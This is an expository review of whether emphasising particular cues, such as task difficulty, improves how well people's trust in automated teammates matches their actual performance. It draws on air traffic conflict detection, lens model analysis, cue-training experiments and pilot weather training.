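# Can Emphasising Particular Cues Improve Calibration Between People and Automated Teammates?

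## What calibration means and how emphasising cues is supposed to improve it

Calibration is the match between how well a person expects a machine to perform and how well it does perform. People can expect too much or too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews both cases and supplied much of the vocabulary that later researchers use.

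One proposed remedy is to direct people's attention to particular features of the situation, especially the difficulty of the task, so that they can tell when the machine is likely to fail. A cue is any observable feature from which a person infers difficulty or likely success, such as fog on the road or a hesitant phrase in a chatbot's answer. Emphasis is any instruction, feedback, practice or display meant to give a chosen cue more weight in a person's judgement. The machine can be anything from an alarm to an AI agent, and it is an automated teammate if it does part of a task it shares with a person. The observer is the person who watches the machine perform and judges it, whether or not they also do the task.

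### A controller and a conflict-detection tool

US air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports have a program called Conflict Probe. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the Federal Aviation Administration, described the version then in use. The program combines each aircraft's current speed and heading with its filed flight plan and looks up to 20 minutes ahead. When it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, a red number appears in a list on the controller's workstation, and the controller has to decide whether it deserves attention. Controllers generally thought too many of the alerts were false or a nuisance.

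Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers* that a conventional conflict display becomes obsolete as soon as an aircraft deviates from its planned trajectory. Wind, variations in speed and slow pilot reactions all add error to its predictions, causing false alarms or missed conflicts. A controller who has just heard a pilot ask to fly around a storm therefore has reason to doubt the next prediction about that aircraft, but no particular reason to doubt predictions about other aircraft.

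Even the machine's side of the comparison, its reliability, is hard to determine. Rein and colleagues pooled 12 earlier studies and estimated that an aid has to be right about 65% of the time before it improves joint performance, though the confidence interval was wide (39% to 72%). Conflict Probe met that threshold if analysts counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly left unflagged, but fell short if they counted none. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 aircraft pairs, suppose ten are on course for a conflict. A tool that flags nine of the ten, and another 30 pairs by mistake, is right about 969 pairs, or 97%, yet 30 of its 39 alerts are false. An engineer who calls this tool accurate and a controller who complains of constant false alarms would both be correct, so a claim about calibration means little unless it specifies which cases are counted.

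### What people expect and what they do

Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, take a broader view and ask whether people also judge a machine's purpose and methods correctly. Trust in the narrower sense of how well a person expects the machine to perform is easier to test, because that expectation can be compared with the machine's error rate.

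Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the machine's output, delegating a job to it or overriding it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, and experiments show that the two can diverge. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or trust it moderately and still prefer to rely on her own skill.

Overtrust is trust above the machine's actual performance, and undertrust is trust below it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* turns these definitions into a formal test. Lucas and colleagues illustrate both problems with a warehouse robot. A worker who wrongly assumes the robot can avoid collisions may get hurt, while a worker who doubts a working collision-avoidance system stays unnecessarily far away and gets less done.

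People easily confuse calibration with resolution, which is how well a person's trust separates the cases the machine gets right from those it gets wrong. Lee and See describe resolution as poor when large differences in a machine's capability correspond to only small differences in trust. They add that trust can be more or less specific, since it may apply to a whole system or to one of its functions, and may follow the machine's long-run record or its current performance. Advocates of emphasising cues mostly want to improve resolution by making trust specific to the situation.

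### Why an accurate average can still mislead

Suppose an aid is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, and that 80% of cases are routine. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. An observer who expects 88% accuracy on every case is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. Her trust is 7 percentage points too low on routine cases and 28 points too high on unusual ones, and she can't use it to decide which answers to check.

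Suppose also that she gets 75% right on either kind of case when she does the task herself. Her results then depend on when she accepts the aid's answer.

| What the observer does | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| Works alone | 75% |
| Accepts a random 80% of the aid's answers | 85.4% |
| Accepts every answer | 88% |
| Overrides the aid on unusual cases only | 91% |
| Always picks the right answer when either has it | 97% |

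The bottom row is an upper limit, calculated on the assumption that her mistakes and the aid's are independent. The three-point difference between 88% and 91% comes entirely from the unusual cases. Of the 200 unusual cases in every 1,000, the aid gets 120 right and she gets 150 right.

An observer can gain those three points without perfect calibration. Suppose another observer expects the aid to be right on 80% of routine cases and 45% of unusual ones, undertrusting it by 15 points on both. If he accepts the aid whenever he expects it to beat his own 75% accuracy, he accepts it on routine cases, overrides it on unusual ones and reaches 91%. The observer whose estimate is accurate only on average follows the same rule, accepts the aid on every case and stays at 88%.

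The gain also depends on the person's own skill, which calibration doesn't measure. Cases that are hard for the aid may be hard for her too. If she is only 55% accurate on unusual cases, overriding the aid on them brings overall accuracy to 87%, one percentage point lower than always accepting its answer, however well she understands the aid.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. It separates knowing a model's average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong, and calls the second ability discrimination. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models' confidence in their own factual answers typically scores between 0.70 and 0.85. In the invented example, an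 observer who used the split between routine and unusual cases perfectly would score about 0.77. One good cue can help a lot and still leave many errors unmarked, since a third of the aid's mistakes are in routine cases.

An average also becomes inaccurate when the mix of cases changes. If half the cases become unusual, the same aid is right 77.5% of the time, and an observer who still expects 88% overtrusts it. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, make a similar point about drivers, whose trust may be well calibrated for some situations and poorly for others. They would measure drivers' experience by the range of situations they have met, because driving thousands of kilometres of gentle motorway curves teaches them very little about other situations.

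### Readiness to accept

People can change their results by becoming more willing to accept or reject whatever the machine produces. This general willingness is called response bias, and it is distinct from the ability to tell good output from bad. In the table, the observer who accepts a random 80% of answers relies on the aid as often as the one who overrides it on unusual cases, but their results differ (85.4% versus 91%) because they rely on it in different cases.

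Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, puts a number on each. Let H be the share of the machine's correct answers that a person accepts, and F the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts good and bad output equally often. A positive c is a lean towards rejecting and a negative c a lean towards accepting. Overriding on unusual cases gives H = 86% and F = 33%, so d′ is about 1.5 and c about −0.3. For the random accepter H and F are both 80%, which makes d′ zero and c about −0.8.

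Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. The 80% is weak evidence of good judgement, because people also kept their own answer 66% of the time when the AI was right. These rates give a c of about 0.6, meaning that people mostly kept to their own view, and a d′ of about 0.4, meaning that they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

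How ready people should be to rely on an automated teammate depends on the consequences of mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A controller who checks a false alarm loses a little time, while one who dismisses a true alarm may contribute to a collision. The controller can therefore sensibly act on many doubtful alerts, even if the percentage of correct decisions falls.

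### What studies measure under the name of calibration

"Team calibration" can mean accurate trust, well-placed reliance or better joint results. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 papers and found definitions of all these kinds. Some researchers ask whether perceived performance matches actual performance. Others ask whether people follow correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, and one team in effect measured the accuracy of the final decisions. The observer who undertrusts the aid by 15 points everywhere would fail on accurate trust but get the best realistic result in the table, so a finding about one of these can't be assumed to hold for another.

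Many studies of trust do not measure how closely trust matches reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers and found that researchers most often compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. If people trusted the more reliable system more, researchers counted their trust as calibrated. Someone who expects an aid to be right on 99% of routine cases and 90% of unusual ones would pass this test even if the aid were right on only 60% of the unusual ones. Other teams used the correlation between trust and reliability, which has much the same problem.

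In 18 papers, researchers compared how much people relied on automation with an ideal amount. In one experiment, participants searching images for dangerous vehicles could hand some of the images to an automated aid. Handing over 18 images counted as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. This method detects excessive reliance, but Wischnewski and colleagues warn that people may delegate simply to save work, whatever they think of the machine.

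People's own belief that their trust is right is even weaker evidence. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choosing. Users who trusted their system more were also more confident that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those who were more confident relied on it more (0.60). Measuring calibration requires a record of what the machine got right and wrong, but Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed. Rehman cautions that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration, and a group of confident users who trusted their systems too much could produce the same figures.

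### The argument for emphasis

The core of the case for emphasising cues is Lee and See's argument that automation may perform well in some circumstances and badly in others, so people who are sensitive to those circumstances should trust it more appropriately. They cite training that had this effect for air traffic controllers, whose decision aids were more reliable in some situations than in others. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* recommends that such systems provide cues such as uncertainty indicators, after an experiment suggested that physicians may struggle to notice an AI's malfunctions. Moving from the general idea to the advice that a trainer or designer should emphasise a particular cue requires five premises.

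1. People give cues the wrong weight when they judge the machine.
2. Emphasis can change those weights.
3. The emphasised cue is valid for this machine.
4. Better judgement changes reliance, and the change improves joint results.
5. The gain survives workload, time and new tasks.

Cue weight is how strongly a cue influences a person's judgement, and cue validity is how strongly it predicts the machine's success. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a clear mismatch between the two, using models that are now several generations old. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate, so length had weight but no validity. Emphasising a cue adds nothing when people already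 weight it correctly.

Emphasis may not shift the intended weight. An observer who hears that the aid is poor on unusual cases may override it more often on those cases, or she may become warier of all its answers. If she overrides a random fifth of its answers, joint accuracy falls from 88% to 85.4%, yet researchers who counted only the wrong answers she rejected would record an improvement. Good evidence for emphasis therefore has to show better resolution, since a shift in response bias alone can increase the number of wrong answers rejected.

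Task difficulty is a risky cue because it may not be valid. The term can refer to human difficulty, which is how often people fail a task, or machine difficulty, which is how often a given machine fails the same task. A crowded sector may make a controller's work harder without affecting software that checks every pair of aircraft the same way. An unplanned turn may make the software's prediction wrong but cause little trouble for a controller who heard the pilot announce it. Suppose training teaches an observer to override the aid on the fifth of cases that people find hardest, but the aid is right on 88% of cases, both in that fifth and in the rest. If her own accuracy drops to 60% on the hardest cases, the joint result is 82.4%, almost six points lower than if she had accepted all of the aid's answers.

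Better judgement must then change what people do. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the factors that affect whether someone who trusts a machine relies on it, and an observer who knows that unusual cases are risky may still leave half of them to the aid. That alone cuts the gain in the worked example from three points to one and a half. She must also perform better than the aid on the cases she takes over, and understanding the machine does not guarantee that she will.

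There is limited evidence on whether gains last. The 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed reported laboratory and online experiments but no field studies, and few recruited experts. Gains can also be lost when the machine changes. Suppose an update raises the aid's accuracy on unusual cases from 60% to 90%. Accepting every answer would now give 94% accuracy, but an observer who still overrides the aid on unusual cases, as she learned to do, would stay at 91%.

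## Which cues people use to judge how difficult a task is

People often choose badly when to switch automation on, and *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) notes that earlier work suggested this may be because they misjudge how difficult the task is. If so, they should be giving the wrong weight to the cues from which they infer difficulty, as the first premise of the case for emphasis holds. Testing this means comparing the weight people give each cue with its validity, which is how well it predicts actual difficulty. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model shows both in a single diagram.

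### The lens model

The model starts with what psychologists call the criterion, something in the environment that a person can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or the difficulty of a task. The person judges the criterion by combining cues that indicate it imperfectly, much as a lens gathers rays of light. Cue validities link the cues to the criterion on one side of the lens, and cue weights link them to the judgement on the other.

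*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a study that Kenneth Hammond published in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to Rorschach inkblots. Hammond correlated each feature with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test to get its validity, and with each clinician's estimates to get its weight. The correlation between a clinician's estimates and the test scores, called achievement, had a median of 0.47 across the clinicians.

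The lens model equation breaks achievement into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between judgement and criterion.
- R_e is environmental predictability, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion.
- R_s is consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the person's judgements.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
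- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

The equation follows from splitting both the criterion and the judgement into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. With both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). Regression leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, so only the product of the two predicted parts and the product of the two remainders contribute to the correlation between criterion and judgement.

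Achievement (r_a) is a correlation, so it is closer to resolution than to calibration. If an observer underestimates an aid's accuracy by 15 percentage points on every kind of case, her r_a doesn't change, because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation. It also doesn't fall if her estimates rise and fall with the truth but over far too narrow a range. Training may therefore improve achievement while leaving people's average trust as wrong as before.

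### What emphasis can change

Suppose a woman watches a machine search aerial photographs for vehicles and judges how hard each photograph is for the machine. She has three cues: how cluttered the scene is, how closely the vehicles resemble their background, and how long the session has lasted. These cues correlate 0.7, 0.4 and 0 with the machine's difficulty, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 with her judgements. If the cues are unrelated to one another and C is zero, her achievement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.50. R_e is 0.81 throughout the table below, and the middle three rows assume that emphasis doesn't change the size of the random part of her judgements.

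| The observer's use of cues | G | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any emphasis | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Stops using session length | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Doubles the weight of clutter | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Doubles the weight of session length | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Uses ideal weights with no random variation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

A person judging a task's difficulty becomes more accurate by giving more weight to the useful cue than by ignoring the useless one. This is because much of their error is random variation, which has less effect when the useful cue has more weight. Giving more weight to the useless cue makes their judgements more consistent but less accurate, so a trainer who looked only at consistency might mistake the change for progress.

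Emphasising cues is mainly meant to improve G, though it may also raise or lower R_s. It can't raise R_e, which depends on the task and the available cues. A display that adds a new valid cue can raise R_e, but it does so by giving the observer new information.

C is harder to interpret because it can differ from zero either when people use a helpful cue that the researchers left out or when they use a listed cue in a way that a straight line doesn't capture. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found that C averaged 0.13 in studies where people had to assess the cues themselves, and often identify them too, compared with 0.03 where experimenters supplied the values. An experienced operator may therefore know something that isn't on the trainer's list, and training that fixes her attention on the list could lead her to neglect it.

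Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. Achievement averaged 0.55, with means of 0.81 for G, 0.80 for R_s, 0.79 for R_e and 0.05 for C. Those four means give 0.53 in the equation, slightly below the observed average, because a product of averages can differ from an average of products. Correct weights (G = 1) would raise the result to 0.65, perfect consistency (R_s = 1) to 0.64, and perfectly predictive cues (R_e = 1) to 0.65. On these figures, wrong weights, inconsistency and poor cues each reduce achievement by about the same amount.

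That probably overstates how much wrong weights reduce achievement in a typical task. The median of G was 0.91, so a minority of tasks with badly matched weights pulls the mean down. With G at 0.91, perfect weights would add only about 0.06 to achievement. G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in tasks with fewer, so emphasis could help more where people must weigh many cues, as controllers and pilots do. These averages cover general prediction problems rather than judgements of automated teammates in particular, and people may well be worse at weighing cues about an unfamiliar machine.

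Hammond used the equation to compare kinds of feedback, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Feedback can show people the outcome of each judgement, the weights they have been giving the cues, or the true relations between the cues and the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the last kind, called task information, was the most effective. It is also the closest to emphasising cues, since it amounts to telling people which cues matter and by how much.

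### Central and peripheral cues

Research on perceived difficulty divides cues into two groups. Central cues are features of the task itself, such as the number of objects on a screen or how fast they move. Peripheral cues come from the experience of doing the task, and include performance feedback and the time already spent on the task.

Lisa Vangsness and Michael Young tested both groups of cues in a 2019 experiment using a video game whose difficulty they varied along five dimensions. Players based their judgements of difficulty mainly on central cues, which were valid, but they also used peripheral cues, even when those had no validity. They also judged the game to be easier as time went on.

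Whether it is a mistake to judge difficulty by errors depends on where people learned to do so. Outside the laboratory, hard tasks usually produce more errors, so someone who takes a run of errors as a sign of difficulty will usually be right. An experimenter can break this link, and people who keep using the cue will then become less accurate, even though it was reasonable to learn it. To avoid this problem, Brunswik proposed representative design, which means sampling situations so that cues keep the relations they have in ordinary life. Kaufmann and colleagues complain that many studies cite him without sampling situations this way.

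The drift towards "easier" is also ambiguous. Practice can make a game easier for the player, in which case time on task is a valid cue to how difficult the player finds it, but not to how difficult it is for a machine whose skill stays fixed. For example, a supervisor who grows comfortable with inspection images over a shift may feel that the images are getting easier, but that would be a poor reason to expect fewer errors from the software that inspects them.

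Asking people about difficulty can change the cues they use. In Vangsness and Young's *More isn't always better* (2020), participants judged a task's difficulty while doing it, and the researchers varied how often they asked for these judgements. When prompted frequently, participants attended more to peripheral cues than to central ones. Frequent prompts also made judgements less accurate in a visual search task and lowered performance on a standardised exam. The two experiments didn't establish why frequent prompts had these effects.

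This result suggests that measuring people's cue weights could change them. Estimating a person's weights takes many judgements from that person (participants in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled made 88 each on average), and the repeated questions may push the weights towards peripheral cues. Similarly, a screen that keeps asking operators how hard the current case is, in order to focus them on difficulty, might instead focus them on their own performance.

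### Watching and doing

People who do a task can judge its difficulty partly from their own effort, hesitations and guesses. Someone who only watches a machine do the task sees just the task and perhaps the results. If peripheral cues come mainly from doing the task, observers might rely more on central cues, and so judge difficulty differently from people who share the work with the machine.

Vangsness and Jade Driggs state their finding in the title of their paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 2022 meeting, *Cue Use is Unaffected by Covertly Performing a Task*. This implies that an observer who quietly does the task while watching uses the same cues as one who only watches. Two accounts of how people judge difficulty for someone else could explain the finding.

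According to the simulation account, an observer judges how difficult a task is by imagining doing it and noticing how much she struggles. According to the theory account, she applies general beliefs about what makes such tasks hard, such as that a crowded picture takes longer to search. Finding no difference between observers who covertly do the task and those who don't can't show which account is right, because both can explain it. An observer who uses a theory may consult the same cues either way, and one who simulates may already run the task in her head without being asked.

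Other work suggests that the accounts overlap. *Pretending not to know* describes experiments in which people who knew the solution to a guessing game played as though they didn't. They needed about as many guesses as genuine players, and their decisions slowed under uncertainty in much the same way. Their peers couldn't tell they were pretending, although statistical analysis found signs of overacting. The pretenders seem to have simulated not knowing the answer by using a simplified model of how minds work, which is close to a theory.

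People appear to have a good internal model of how hard a visual search will be, at least for themselves. *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate* states this finding in its title, and "person-specific" matters most for judging a teammate. If an observer's knowledge fits her own way of searching, it may fit a colleague's less well and a machine's even less, since software may not share her trouble with clutter. How readily people project human difficulty onto AI is a separate question, but they could do so by imagining the task with their own abilities.

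Emphasis should work differently under the two accounts. Suppose a trainer tells an observer that clutter doesn't affect the vehicle-finding software. If the observer relies on a theory, she can revise it and stop trusting the software less on cluttered photographs. If she relies on simulation, each cluttered photograph will still feel hard, and she will have to correct for that feeling every time, which she may fail to do when busy. An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by giving observers that instruction and checking whether they still trust the software less on photographs they find hard themselves.

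### Wrong weights and missing information

People may misjudge a machine because they misuse the cues they have or because they lack a cue that matters. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes these possibilities with a model adapted from research on how people judge one another. In this model, accuracy depends on whether the system's cues are relevant and available, and whether the person detects them and uses them properly.

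When a pilot asks to fly around a storm, the request is a cue to the air traffic controller that the next automated conflict prediction may be less reliable. If she hears the request but trusts the prediction as much as before, she has given the cue too little weight. If she misses it because she is talking to another aircraft, the cue was available but she didn't detect it, and training her to listen for such requests might help. If a colleague takes over the sector a minute later and nobody passes the request on, he has no cue to weigh, and training him to take such requests seriously won't help until someone tells him about this one.

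A cue that a person never notices and one that she notices but dismisses both have a weight of zero in a lens model, so researchers can't distinguish them from the statistics alone. They can find out which happened by pointing out the cue, without saying how much it matters, and seeing whether her judgement changes. If it does, she had missed the cue, and if not, she needs to learn its importance.

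The cues that people are most likely to weight wrongly are those that are easy to see but predict nothing. For example, the video game players used invalid peripheral cues, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants were more confident in a language model's explanations when they were longer. The first premise therefore holds for some cues, but it is much less secure as a general claim about people, because their weights closely match the environment in the typical lens model task.

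Some errors are unavoidable however people weight the cues. If two photographs look the same on every cue but the machine finds the vehicle in only one, no observer can tell from those cues which search will fail.

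## Whether people can be trained to give one cue more weight

Emphasis is useful only if it changes how much weight people give a cue, as the second premise assumes. The most direct evidence comes from *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues* (Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche, 2017), in which people judged how hard their own split-second responses had felt. The researchers identified cues that shape this feeling, then trained people to rely more on one of them.

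### What makes a response feel hard

In the first experiment, 31 people pressed a key to show whether an arrow pointed left or right. A smaller arrow flashed for 34 milliseconds just before it, and the larger arrow masked the smaller one so well that people could do no better than chance at reporting the smaller arrow's direction. The two arrows pointed the same way on half the trials and opposite ways on the rest. When they pointed opposite ways, the smaller arrow prompted the wrong response and people had to overcome it. Psychologists call this response conflict. After each of 640 responses, people said whether it had given them rather more or rather less difficulty.

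Participants called 85.3% of responses easy when the arrows agreed and 56.6% when they conflicted. Fast responses also felt easier than slow ones, and conflict slowed people by 68 milliseconds on average. Conflict still influenced their judgements when the statistical model took speed into account, which suggests they were not only noticing their own slowness.

Repeating the previous response also made a trial feel easier (77.0% against 70.1%), although it sped up responses by only 11 milliseconds and had no detectable effect on errors. Desender and colleagues argue that people treat repetition itself as a sign of ease, regardless of how it affects their performance.

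The experiment also contained an unplanned cue, the hand people responded with. People gave their difficulty ratings with the right hand, which probably slowed that hand's responses to the arrows, and they rated right-hand responses as easy less often. Both differences reversed in a replication with 27 people who gave their ratings with the left hand. If people pick up even a small, accidental predictor of their own performance, that is some reason to think training can change how much weight they give each cue.

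### Three days of training

Desender and colleagues then trained 21 people to judge difficulty by conflict and 25 others to judge it by speed. They told the first group that a hidden arrow sometimes conflicted with the visible one, and that they should rely on how this conflict felt. They told the second group to rely on how fast they had responded. Both groups completed three blocks of 98 trials a day for three consecutive days, rating every response.

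In the middle block each day, people saw "Correct" if their rating matched the cue they were learning to use. Otherwise, they saw a message that their estimate was wrong. For the speed group, a response counted as slow if it took longer than the person's average time for correct responses in the previous block.

In the table, the conflict gap is the share of trials rated easy when the arrows agreed minus the share rated easy when they conflicted. A more negative speed coefficient means slow responses were less likely to be rated easy.

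| Group and measure | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict group: conflict gap (points) | 21.7 | 32.7 | 34.4 |
| Conflict group: speed coefficient | −0.85 | −0.87 | −0.71 |
| Speed group: conflict gap (points) | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Speed group: speed coefficient | −1.90 | −2.30 | −3.26 |

Each group came to rely more on its own cue. In a logistic regression, a response one standard deviation slower cut the odds of an "easy" rating by a factor of about 7 on the first day and 26 on the third. These figures assume that reaction times were scaled by each person's standard deviation, as in the first experiment.

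The conflict group got better at telling the two kinds of trial apart, rather than just becoming readier to call every trial hard. If "easy" responses count as hits on agreeing trials and as false alarms on conflicting trials, the group's sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 1.0, while its response bias (c) stayed at about −0.5.

The size of the gain is less certain, because no group did the task for three days without training. In the first experiment, untrained people showed a conflict gap of 28.7 points, about six points less than the conflict group reached on its third day. The comparison is rough because the hidden arrow appeared for slightly less time in the later experiments, but it suggests that three days of training increased the gap only modestly.

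Training on one cue also reduced the use of another. By the second day, conflict had almost no direct effect on the speed group's ratings, though it still affected them by slowing people down. Meanwhile, conflict became a better predictor of their mistakes, with the difference in error rates between conflicting and agreeing trials growing from 13.6 to 25.5 percentage points. A trainer who emphasises task difficulty to people supervising a machine could similarly cause them to neglect another warning sign that was working well.

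### Instruction and feedback

Instructions seemed to affect how people used the conflict cue, while feedback seemed to affect how they used speed. In the first block, before anyone had received feedback, the conflict gap was already 19 points in the group told about conflict and 6 points in the group told about speed. Feedback didn't detectably widen the gap within any session. The speed coefficient did not differ reliably between the groups in the first block, but in the speed group it changed from −1.41 to −2.44 once feedback began, and to −2.59 in the next block.

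Desender and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may lie in the cues. Conflict is either present or absent, so people who learn what the odd feeling on some trials means can start sorting trials at once. Speed varies continuously, so people told to call slow responses difficult still needed feedback to learn which responses counted as slow. People in both groups were also using speed before any feedback, so they learned little from being told to use it.

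The evidence that instruction alone raised the weight of conflict is weaker than it looks, because neither group received neutral instructions. The 19-point gap is smaller than the 28.7 points in the first experiment, where the researchers had encouraged people to use all the information they had. Perhaps the instruction about speed lowered the weight of conflict, and the instruction about conflict did little. A single instruction also doesn't readily explain why the gap kept growing after the first day.

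The effect of feedback on the use of speed may have partly worn off between sessions. The coefficient for speed was −2.34 at the start of the third day, weaker than at the end of the first, and then strengthened to −3.71 after more feedback. If the pattern is real, trainers who rely on feedback would need to repeat it.

### Changed experience or compliance

Desender and colleagues ask whether the training changed how difficult the responses felt or whether people complied with the instructions. Compliance could easily explain the speed group's results, because someone who knows that the experimenter wants slow responses called difficult can call them difficult without finding them any harder.

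This explanation is less complete for the conflict group, who could hardly have sorted trials by a hidden arrow unless they felt something. After training, they were better at guessing the hidden arrow's direction when an ordinary arrow followed it (d′ rose from 0.18 to 0.61), and those whose ratings had changed most tended to improve most. They may have reasoned that if a trial felt hard, the hidden arrow must have pointed the opposite way from the ordinary one. However, some people in this group could see the hidden arrow slightly, and the researchers couldn't rule out that seeing it better explained part of the improvement.

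Compliance might be good enough for someone who supervises a machine. A controller who discounts an alert because she was trained to gets the same result as one who discounts it because she feels uneasy about it. But a rule she has to remember is easier to drop than a feeling later, when she is busy and nobody is checking her ratings.

### From one's own responses to a machine's

Someone judging a teammate lacks the two cues on which Desender and colleagues trained people. An observer feels no conflict when a machine chooses between two answers, and her own reaction time is information about herself, not the machine. She may see how long the machine takes, but whether a slow answer indicates a hard case depends on the software.

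The feedback is a bigger obstacle to applying the result, because it rewarded people for agreeing with the cue whether or not their responses had been difficult by any other standard. The same procedure could presumably teach people to rely on a useless cue, such as session length in the vehicle-finding example. The experiment therefore supports the second premise, that emphasis can change the weight people give a cue, but does not show that the change improves their judgement.

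The training also prompted people often, as each person rated 882 responses. Vangsness and Young found that frequent questions about difficulty draw people towards peripheral cues. A person's own speed is such a cue, so the questioning might explain some of the speed group's change. It can't explain all of it, because the conflict group answered just as many questions and relied on speed slightly less by the third day. Explicit training may therefore be able to counteract the effect of frequent prompts.

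Showing people the truth can be less effective than rewarding them for using a cue. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) studied judgements of learning (JOLs), which are people's predictions of what they will remember. In their first experiment, 156 students learned three lists of 40 words and, after each word, predicted their chance of recalling it. Some words were in large type, and the students knew that they would study half the words twice.

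The students gave too little weight to a second chance to study and too much to type size when predicting their recall. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much variation a factor explains once other factors are set aside, a second chance to study scored 0.86 for recall but 0.03 for predictions, while type size scored 0.04 for recall and 0.33 for predictions. After each list, some students saw which words they had recalled, others saw this beside their own predictions, and others saw earlier students' results with an explanation of the usual mistakes. None of these groups corrected the weight they gave the cues more than students who received no feedback.

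A third experiment added an explanation of why large type feels easier to remember and why people overlook the benefit of further study. This partly corrected the neglect, but a fourth experiment with 121 students didn't reproduce the improvement. The students had understood the feedback, since after the second list, 90% of those who answered questions about it said they remembered words better after studying them twice. Even those who had learned this went on predicting much as the control group did, so knowing which cue is valid was not enough to make them use it for each word.

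Two differences in method may explain why Desender and colleagues succeeded where these attempts failed. Desender and colleagues gave feedback straight after each judgement, while Navarro-Báez and colleagues gave it after a whole list. Desender's team also told participants outright when a rating was wrong, so participants didn't have to work out a general lesson from a table and remember to apply it.

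Navarro-Báez and colleagues point out that similar feedback has improved judgements about the external world, where fewer inner feelings compete with what people have learned. A machine is part of the external world, so people may find it easier to change their minds about software than about their own memory. They will lose some of that advantage if they judge how hard a task is for the machine by imagining doing it themselves.

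### Pilots and deteriorating weather

Private pilots who navigate by sight sometimes continue into cloud or poor visibility, often with fatal results. Wiggins and O'Hare (2003), in *Weatherwise*, evaluated a computer program that teaches these pilots to recognise the signs of worsening weather and act on them.

The program first shows pilots a series of pictures and asks whether the weather in each is good enough for visual flight. It gives them only a total score, to make them aware of how poorly they judge this. It then lists the cues to look for, including the cloud base, the colour and density of the clouds, rain showers and clearance above the terrain. Pilots practise finding these cues in an image and then learn which were present. Finally, they watch a filmed flight in five stages and choose when to turn away and where to land.

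Wiggins and O'Hare assigned 66 pilots to two groups. Those who used the program were more likely to say they would use the cues, and there was evidence that they also made more timely decisions in flight. Kim (2011), in *The Effects of Weather Recognition Training on General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment*, adds that these pilots had flown less than 150 hours cross-country, so the result may not hold for experienced pilots.

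Kim ran his own test with 40 pilots, half of whom used the program for about 20 minutes while the others watched a video about fatigue. All then began a simulated flight of 132 nautical miles, during which visibility fell from ten miles to one and the cloud came down. The trained pilots flew 26.6 nautical miles into bad weather before diverting, compared with 41.3 for the others. The trained pilots also judged cloud height better, but were no better at judging visibility or classifying the weather overall.

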